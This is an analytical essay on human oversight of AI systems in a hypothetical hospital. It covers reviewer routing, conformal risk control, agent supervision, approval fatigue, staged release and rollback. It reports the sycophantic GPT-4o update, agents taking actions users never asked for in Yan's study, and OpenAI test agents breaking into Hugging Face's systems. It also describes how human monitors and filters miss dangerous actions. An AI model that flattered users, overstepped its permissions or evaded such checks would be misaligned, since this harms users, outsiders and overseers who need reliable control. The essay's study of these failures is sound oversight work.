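OpenAI's role matters more because the company sells the model, paid for the study, employs several authors, selected the physician raters, and helped with the analysis and write-up. It also advised Penda on developing the tool. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have biased the results, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

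The ratings are also limited because the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking, where better notes would affect the ratings most. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29).

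An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed colleagues to champion the tool and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. Unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% of visits, and treatment errors fell significantly only after that. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

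Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that tested directly whether patients benefited. It randomised 103 clinicians and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

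The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the tool again kept better records and more often wrote down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a system can point clinicians to errors in their records, but weak evidence that patients recover faster as a result.

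### The routing rule

For the hospital, review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds what it costs. Let p be the chance that a draft is flawed, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the cost of a flaw that reaches a patient and r the cost of one review. The hospital should send the draft to a person if

p × c × L > r, or equivalently p > r / (c × L)

Suppose a review costs £0.50 (30 seconds at £60 an hour) and a flaw costs £50 on average. If reviewers catch 30% of flaws, a draft is worth reviewing when its chance of containing a flaw is above 0.50 / (0.3 × 50), or 3.3%. If they catch 80%, the threshold falls to 1.25%. A hospital with better reviewers should therefore send them more drafts, because each review prevents more harm.

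The average draft has a 2% chance of a flaw, which lies between these two thresholds. Reading a randomly chosen draft costs £0.50 and prevents an average of £0.30 of harm at a 30% catch rate, or £0.80 at 80%. Even at the higher rate, most of that benefit comes from the drafts flagged by the filter described earlier. It flags 670 drafts a day, of which 27% are flawed, compared with only 0.2% of the other 9,330. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate prevents about £10.75 of harm per flagged draft and £0.09 per unflagged one. The hospital should read only the flagged drafts, whichever catch rate applies.

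A slower review can also be worthwhile for flagged drafts. If reading for three minutes instead of 30 seconds raised the catch rate from 30% to 80% (an assumption), each review would cost £2.50 more and prevent £6.70 more harm.

Reviewers can also damage sound drafts, which raises the threshold. If they introduce a £50 error into 1% of the sound drafts they read, each review of a sound draft causes an average of £0.50 of harm on top of the £0.50 it costs. The threshold then rises from 3.3% to about 6.5% at the lower catch rate, and from 1.25% to about 2.5% at the higher one.

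A single cost per flaw can be misleading because flaws range from a missing pleasantry to a fatal dose. The hospital should calculate p × c × L for each kind of flaw and add up the results. Suppose a severe error costs £50,000 and reviewers catch 30% of them. Severe errors alone then justify reading every draft if they occur more often than once in 30,000 drafts. By the earlier calculation for clean tests, 30,000 tests without a severe error only establish that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. It would take about 90,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below 1 in 30,000. Until then, the hospital has to choose between paying for reviews that may be unnecessary and accepting a risk it hasn't measured.

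The catch rate also varies with the kind of error. If a patient's record omits their blood thinner, the nurse is no more likely than the filter to flag ibuprofen as dangerous. For such errors c is close to zero, so sending her the draft achieves almost nothing, however likely the flaw is. The hospital would do better to have the system ask patients which medicines they take.

### Where the chance of a flaw comes from

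The rule needs an estimate of p for each draft. One source is the model's token probabilities, which software can combine into a confidence score for the whole draft or for an important part of it, such as a dose. But these probabilities describe wording, so the score can be low even when every likely version gives the same dose. If a model is equally likely to write "400 mg" or "two 200 mg tablets", each version gets a probability of only 50%. A model can also write a false statement with high confidence because the statement was repeated in its training data. The hospital could instead prompt the model to state its confidence, but that answer is also generated text and needs checking.

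Comparing several samples by meaning avoids the problem of wording. The system drafts five replies to the same message, and software checks whether they mean the same thing, for example whether they all give the same dose. If they differ, the model was probably guessing. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because a model that gives the same wrong dose 90% of the time will give it in all five drafts 59% of the time. Extra drafts also require more computing.

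A trained predictor learns from past drafts that clinicians have labelled as flawed or sound. It can combine the model's confidence, the agreement between samples, the filter's score and facts about the case, such as how many medicines the patient takes. But there are few flawed drafts to learn from. An audit of 200 drafts a day finds about four, so collecting 400 would take 100 days. At the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured, there is about a one in five chance that the provider will have changed the model by then. Nurses' corrections would supply labels faster, but if nurses miss 70% of errors, the predictor will learn to treat most flawed drafts as sound.

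Some cases need no estimate. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. The system sends an instruction to a person for review if it contradicts the dose, timing or route in the medication record, omits a safety warning, or scores too low for readability. Such triggers are easy to explain and audit. The paper presents a design without results from users, so nobody yet knows how many flawed instructions the triggers would catch.

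Estimates from any source must be calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the drafts given a 3% chance of a flaw are actually flawed. The hospital can test this by grouping audited drafts by their estimated chance and counting the flawed drafts in each group. Accuracy matters most near the threshold for review. If the estimate is 20% and the true chance is 40%, a person reads the draft either way. But if the estimate is 2% and the true chance is 4%, the draft goes out unread when a person should have seen it.

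The alerts at Penda show how uneven such signals can be. Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the last alert in each category with the physicians' ratings:

| Last alert | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

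For diagnosis and treatment, a red alert meant about twice the risk of a green one, which is useful for deciding what to read first. But raters judged a fifth of the diagnoses with a green tick to be wrong, so a green tick does not mean a diagnosis is safe. For the choice of tests, the colour gave no detectable information, so using it to decide what to review may be no better than choosing at random.

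### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Calibration can be poor without anyone noticing, so a hospital may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on it. Conformal risk control provides one of a limited kind. The hospital first chooses the highest loss it will accept on average. Let the loss be 1 if a flawed draft goes out unread and 0 otherwise, and let the limit, α, be 0.5%, or 50 such drafts a day. Clinicians then label n randomly chosen drafts as flawed or sound. For each possible setting of the threshold, software counts k, the number of flawed drafts in this set that would have gone out unread. The hospital picks the setting that sends the fewest drafts to a person while still satisfying

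(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 2,000 labelled drafts, k can be at most 9. About 40 of the 2,000 will be flawed, so the setting has to send at least 31 of those to a person. For losses that can take other values, the general condition is

n / (n + 1) × (average loss in the labelled set) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss for one draft. In both formulas the extra term stands for the next draft, which nobody has labelled yet, and assumes the worst about it. If the next draft comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. The argument works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A poor score only means that more drafts go to a person.

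Conformal risk control's guarantee requires that the loss never rises when people read more drafts. The share of flawed drafts sent unread meets this condition, but the overall share of flawed replies may not if reviewers introduce errors. The method also can't make reviewers better at catching flaws. If they catch 30% of flawed drafts, reading every draft still leaves 1.4% of replies flawed, so no setting could bring the overall share down to 0.5%.

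As with clean tests, the average can hide frequent errors in a small group. Dialysis patients send 1% of messages, so the hospital could send half of them flawed replies that no staff member had read and still stay within the limit. The average is also taken over all the labelled sets that the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a setting that exceeds the limit. Controlling rare errors still requires many labelled drafts. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs at least 9,999, even if none of them is flawed.

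The guarantee fails when new messages stop resembling the labelled ones. In the earlier example, the overall error rate rose from 2% to 3% when the share of messages about medicines doubled. The same change could push the rate of flawed, unread drafts above the 0.5% limit, even with the same system and threshold. Updating the model can also break the guarantee.

If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the labelled drafts to match. Otherwise it needs fresh labels, and its daily audit of 200 drafts would supply a new set of 2,000 every ten days. The audit has to include drafts that nobody would otherwise have read, or the hospital would never learn about the flaws its threshold misses.

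### Combining the filter and the reviewer

The table compares four ways to use the hospital's reviewers, assuming 30 seconds per draft and the same catch rate for every flaw.

| Drafts that people read | Hours a day | Flawed replies at a 30% catch rate | Flawed replies at an 80% catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 670 chosen at random | 5.6 | 196 | 189 |
| The 670 that the filter flags | 5.6 | 146 | 56 |
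| All 10,000 | 83 | 140 | 40 |

Reading only the flagged drafts gives 90% of the benefit of reading everything and takes about 7% of the time. But the reviewers' skill matters more than how much they read. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate who reads only the flagged drafts leaves far fewer flaws than one with a 30% catch rate who reads everything.

The routing rule also determines how sensitive the filter should be. Under the bell curves assumed earlier for the filter's scores, a draft scoring exactly at the cutoff for a 5% false alarm rate has about a 3.4% chance of being flawed. That is almost the same as the 3.3% threshold for reviewers who catch 30% of errors, so the cutoff suits them. For reviewers who catch 80%, the hospital should lower the cutoff until a draft scoring exactly there has a 1.25% chance of being flawed. The filter would then flag about 1,140 drafts a day, including about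 10% of the sound ones, and flawed replies would fall from 56 to about 48.

People sometimes estimate the combined effect of two controls by multiplying their miss rates. For the filter and a reviewer with an 80% catch rate, that gives 2%, or four drafts a day, as it did for the filter and the judge, but the table gives 56. The four would be correct only under a different arrangement. Suppose the hospital withheld all flagged drafts and had nurses write those replies themselves, while reviewers read the remaining 9,330. A flaw in a draft would then get through only if both controls missed it, and the chance of that is

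P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the filter missed)

The second factor equals the reviewer's ordinary miss rate only if the filter and the reviewer fail independently. When reviewers read only flagged drafts, it is 100%, because they never see the drafts that the filter passes. The catch rates then multiply instead of the miss rates, so 72% (90% × 80%) are caught and 28% of the 200, or 56, remain uncaught.

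Even when reviewers read everything the filter passes, their misses are unlikely to be independent of the filter's, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the flawed drafts are easy to catch, with miss rates of 2% for the filter and 4% for the reviewer, and half are hard, with miss rates of 18% and 36%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if the two controls fail independently within each half, together they miss 3.3% of all flawed drafts, or between six and seven a day instead of four, because most of the flawed drafts that get past the filter are hard for the reviewer too.

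Shared information makes the dependence stronger. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With miss rates of 10% and 20%, a correlation of 0.5 between the filter's misses and the nurse's raises the rate at which both miss from 2% to 8%, or 16 drafts a day. Their misses could be correlated because both rely on the same incomplete medication list, or because the nurse sees that the filter passed the draft and reads it less carefully.

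The hospital can measure the dependence between the two controls by running planted errors past both and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss. With 100 planted errors and these miss rates, it should expect two joint misses if the controls are independent, and eight or more would then occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. Reviewers have to read every planted error, including those the filter flags, without seeing which ones it flagged. Otherwise the hospital would be measuring how nurses respond to the flag, and at Penda that response changed a great deal with coaching.

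## Can a person supervise an agent that acts over many steps?

So far the hospital's system has only written drafts, and a nurse could compare each message with its reply. An agent also uses tools to take actions, such as looking up records, placing orders and sending messages, and it chooses each step based on the last. Suppose the hospital lets an agent handle 100 repeat-prescription requests a day. For each request, the agent checks the patient's record for drug interactions, books any overdue blood test, orders the medicine and tells the patient. Assume each request takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time.

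### How errors add up

If any wrong step spoils the request, and errors are independent, the chance that a request of n steps finishes without error is

P = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

where e is the error rate per step and c is the share of wrong steps that review removes.

| Steps | No review | Review removes half the wrong steps | Review removes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
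| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

Without review, 39 of the day's 100 requests would contain an error. Review that removes half the wrong steps would reduce that to 22.

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a 61% chance of completing a request would succeed on all three of three attempts only 22% of the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, cites a benchmark of service tasks where the gap between occasional and consistent success was large. The review also notes that the 50% success rate used for METR's time horizons is too low for many uses. If errors came at a constant rate, a model that completed ten-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about nine minutes.

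Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. When the pharmacy's software rejects an order, the agent can try again, which makes many wrong steps harmless. But if the agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 3, it can carry out the remaining 47 steps perfectly and still order medicine for the wrong person. A person who checked those steps one at a time might find no errors.

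The hospital could instead review each request once, at the end, which would take 100 reviews a day instead of 5,000. If the reviewer catches half the flawed requests and repairs each one completely, 20 flawed requests remain, slightly fewer than with step-by-step review. But by the time of the review, the agent has already acted, and staff can't undo everything it did. They can cancel a blood test, but a patient may already have read a message saying to double the dose.

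A person can't realistically read everything either. Assuming ten seconds a step, reading 5,000 steps a day would take about 14 hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists other things an overseer may need to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice.

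### Where a person can step in

A person can act at five points, and each gives a different view of the work.

| Point | What it reveals | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goal and limits | What the agent has permission to do | How it will interpret the instructions in cases nobody foresaw |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstanding, before anything has happened | Whether the agent will keep to the plan |
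| Approving single actions | The exact action, before it takes effect | What the action adds up to with earlier and later ones |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent that is stuck or has wandered off the task | Errors that look like normal progress |
| Inspecting the result | What the agent produced | Side effects elsewhere, and how it got there |

A person who approves actions one at a time can miss the harm they do in combination. The hospital's agent might be allowed to read the appointment list and to email a contractor, yet nobody would want it to do one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined effect of the agent's actions. People who used the screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log,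 but the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Software developers were early users of agents. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work at least once a week for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers talked most about reviewing results. They also set instructions beforehand and drafted plans with the agent, but they rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

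Developers used several shortcuts to keep the reviewing manageable. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do, and one said he didn't care what happened in between. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, which is a hard condition to meet. Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.

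Developers checked agents' work least when they were least familiar with the technology. One participant said he had to trust the model about software libraries he had never used, and another released a feature written in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. A third gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can miss the same errors, just as a model and its judge can.

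Developers in the interviews also had trouble reading more carefully because code they hadn't written was hard to follow. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. After each correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have altered other parts. Redirecting an agent in the middle of a task often failed, so they stopped it and started over with a new prompt. The hospital can start over only if the agent hasn't yet sent the order.

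Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They may be right, but whether a shortcut is safe depends on how often it fails, which interviews can't measure. For example, interviews can't establish how often an agent departs from its plan. The participants were also heavy users at well-resourced companies who gave their agents small tasks, so supervision is probably harder in most other settings.

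A larger survey suggests that people vary in how carefully they review an agent's requests for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, so actual review is probably less careful.

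### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Many then turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

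*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user would have struggled to judge it. Reports like these can't show how often automatic approval causes problems, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

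Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of an agent's steps are right, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

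The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, as in the earlier example of the filter and the nurse.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. The article also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, which the hospital would need to know before relying on a similar one. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users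 chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Even when prompts describe each action in plain language, people approve many actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model approved the routine actions and passed the other 10, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more careful. Some of the seven were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm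 a flight, and participants may have welcomed the help.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that using an agent weakens a person's ability to oversee it. Users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the system at the same time, and most of what they see is routine, so they approve quickly. They also get less practice at the work itself and become less able to judge it, which is Bainbridge's old argument about automation. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a provider trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that users check even less.

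The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue, but a decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from studies of other kinds of work, such as the colonoscopy study, and from users' own reports. The feedback loop is a hypothesis that the paper doesn't test.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest remedies for both the developers of agents and those who deploy them. Developers could add friction at important moments, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on, and could group related actions for the user to review together. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, plant known errors and have people regularly do the work without the agent. They could also make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. For example, a nurse with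 a daily target for closing requests has a reason to review them less carefully.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Software that records how long each review takes can show when a nurse's attention is slipping, but it is also workplace surveillance, and a nurse who knows about it can leave the window open for longer without reading. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. The paper recommends combining several remedies, but doesn't measure how well any combination works.

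The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors say these would help, but a tired person won't read them closely. The third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has shown this, and that ratings from inattentive users are a poor basis for such training.

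Anthropic's experiment suggests a stronger objection, that software can do much of the checking better than people can. If we assume that five of the hospital's 5,000 daily steps are dangerous, an automated check that catches 89% of them would miss about one every two days, while reviewers who performed like the testers would miss more than four a day. The paper itself recommends automated checks for whatever doesn't need human judgement. But catching a dangerous command is a different task from deciding whether a patient should still be taking a medicine, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

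Experienced users may also have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users approve more actions automatically. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking every action and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

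That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. About a third of them supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and nobody counted the errors they let through. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own model to classify the actions, and it found that the model sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

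### Limits that need no constant attention

Some limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. The simplest is to withhold access, such as by not giving the hospital's agent a login for ordering controlled drugs. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent with a harmless-looking job and unrestricted credentials. They also warn that having a button for taking over doesn't prove that anyone is in control. They recommend widening an agent's authority only as evidence accumulates that its operators can detect and recover from failures.

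The hospital should enforce such limits in ordinary software where it can. Yan built a tool that uses a model to sort an agent's functions by consequence, such as spending or deleting, so a user can ban a whole category. In a simulation, a ban failed to stop 14% of the functions it should have covered.

Caps limit the damage a faulty agent can do. A cap of £20 per order would still let it spend £2,000 on 100 orders, so the hospital also needs a daily limit. Similarly, if the agent can send at most 20 messages an hour and staff notice a fault after three hours, no more than 60 patients have received a wrong message. Caps don't keep an agent to its task, though. The unrequested actions in Yan's simulation included a $12 insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass, and a $50 cap would have allowed both.

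Developers can make many of an agent's actions reversible. The agent can move a file to an archive instead of deleting it, or place an order that the pharmacy holds for an hour before dispensing. Someone still has to notice a mistaken order within that hour, but doesn't have to watch the agent as it works. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action.

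That leaves a short list of consequential acts for a person to confirm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks forbidden ones, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software stops harmless actions if the categories are too coarse, and somebody has to maintain a long set of rules if they are too fine.

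Users don't seem to draw up such lists well on their own. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and an employer that wants a firm limit should set that limit itself.

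Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents are irreversible, which would be 40 of the hospital's 5,000 daily steps. The hospital's number would be higher, because nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software work, while each of the hospital's requests ends with an order and a message to a patient. If the nurse confirmed both, she would make 200 decisions a day. At three minutes each, they would take ten hours, less than the 14 hours needed to glance at every step for ten seconds. Three minutes would also give her time to open the medication list and check that the agent has the right patient.

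## How much harm can staged release, rollback and pauses prevent?

A nurse who confirms an agent's orders stops bad orders one at a time. If a new version of the whole system is worse than the old one, the hospital also has to limit how many patients it reaches and withdraw it quickly. The harm that a bad version does before then is roughly

extra harm = users exposed per day × extra failure rate × days to detect the problem and act

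Staged release keeps the number of exposed users small, and a rehearsed rollback shortens the time to act.

### A bad update at the hospital

Suppose an update raises the share of flawed drafts from 2% to 3%. By the earlier calculation, auditors need about 1,400 drafts to detect the rise, which takes seven days at 200 a day. If every patient gets the new version at once, 700 extra flawed drafts go out in that time (10,000 a day × 0.01 × 7 days), ignoring any that nurses correct. If only 5% of patients get it, and clinicians audit all 500 of their drafts each day after sending, they detect the rise in about three days, and 15 extra flawed drafts go out (500 a day × 0.01 × 3 days).

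The second plan also uses more audits, so the table separates the two effects.

| Patients on the new version | Audits a day | Days to detect | Extra flawed drafts by then | Extra flawed drafts per further day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 200 | 7 | 700 | 100 |
| 100% | 500 | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 5% | 200 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| 5% | 500 (all) | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 (all) | 14 | 14 | 1 |

Once clinicians audit every draft, shrinking the release further hardly reduces the harm before detection. They still need to review 1,400 drafts to detect the problem, and those drafts contain about 14 extra flaws however slowly they arrive. A 1% release takes two weeks to produce that many drafts, but it does less harm if the hospital is slow to act after detection.

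The figure of 15 also depends on the test detecting the rise, and a test with 80% power misses a real rise one time in five. If the hospital then gave the version to everyone and took another seven days to notice the rise, 700 more flawed drafts would go out. Averaged over both outcomes, the plan would produce about 155 extra flawed drafts. An intermediate step at 25% of patients, with 500 audits a day for three days, would reduce the average to about 58 if the two tests miss independently.

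For a small rise like this one, most of the delay comes from detecting it. If the new version instead got half its drafts wrong, auditors would notice within the first dozen they checked, and nearly all the harm would come from the time it took to switch back. At full release, each hour before the switch would produce about 200 extra flawed drafts.

### What a small release misses

Some harms are too rare to show up in a small staged release. Suppose the update doubles the rate of severe errors from 1 to 2 in 10,000 drafts. A three-day release to 5% of patients produces 1,500 drafts. The chance that at least one contains a severe error is 26% at the new rate and 14% at the old one, so the hospital will probably see none either way.

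Other harms appear too slowly for a short staged release to catch. Suppose the new version stops reminding patients about a blood test, and the first of them falls ill six weeks later. A hospital that widened the release after three days will by then have sent 390,000 replies to the whole network. It could keep a random 5% of patients on the old version for several months and compare the two groups, but a small difference in emergency visits would still take a long time to detect.

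The trial could also miss harm to small groups of patients. Dialysis patients would send about 15 of the 1,500 messages. If the new version gave dangerous advice in 10% of its replies to them, there would be a 21% chance that none of the 15 replies contained any. A hospital that ran the trial at a single clinic without a dialysis unit would include none of these patients. It should instead choose patients at random and add extra patients from small, high-risk groups.

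A few problems appear only at full scale. If 20% of the new drafts include advice to ring the clinic, up from 10%, a 5% release adds 50 calls a day, which the receptionists can handle, but a full release adds 1,000.

An organisation can also stage a release by task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes plans to do this with Astra, a model that the company believes can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced security functions to a group of testers first, and then to more people doing defensive work. The hospital could similarly let a new version answer everyone's questions about appointments while the old version still answers questions about medicines.

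### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small release also fails if the organisation measures the wrong thing during it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this.

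The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One trained the model with an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of past answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

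Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on sessions with expert testers. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

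Some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

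That was fast compared with the hospital's seven-day audit. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Neither account estimates how many users were harmed. If one in 100,000 weekly users had been harmed (an assumption), that would be 5,000 people.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users' approval was part of both the training signal and OpenAI's assessment of the trial, so a model that had learned to please people would score well on both. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as answers that exploit quirks in the people who rate them without being better. Testing on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The hospital would repeat the mistake if it judged a new version by patients' ratings, since a patient may well prefer a reply that calls the chest pain nothing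 to worry about.

In its first account of the problem, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
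- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The first change is the most important, but it is hard to say how much weight an expert's unease deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, an objection is weak evidence of a problem. Still, delaying an update by a week to investigate is usually much less disruptive than withdrawing it from 500 million people.

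### When somebody else notices first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents, so the people exposed were outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is the source for the dates from 16 to 20 July.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
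| 11–13 July | The intrusion takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents. OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
| 19 July | OpenAI connects suspicious activity inside its own systems to its evaluation and starts to revoke credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks for help with revoking Hugging Face credentials, learns that this has already happened, and realises that its agents were responsible |
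| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

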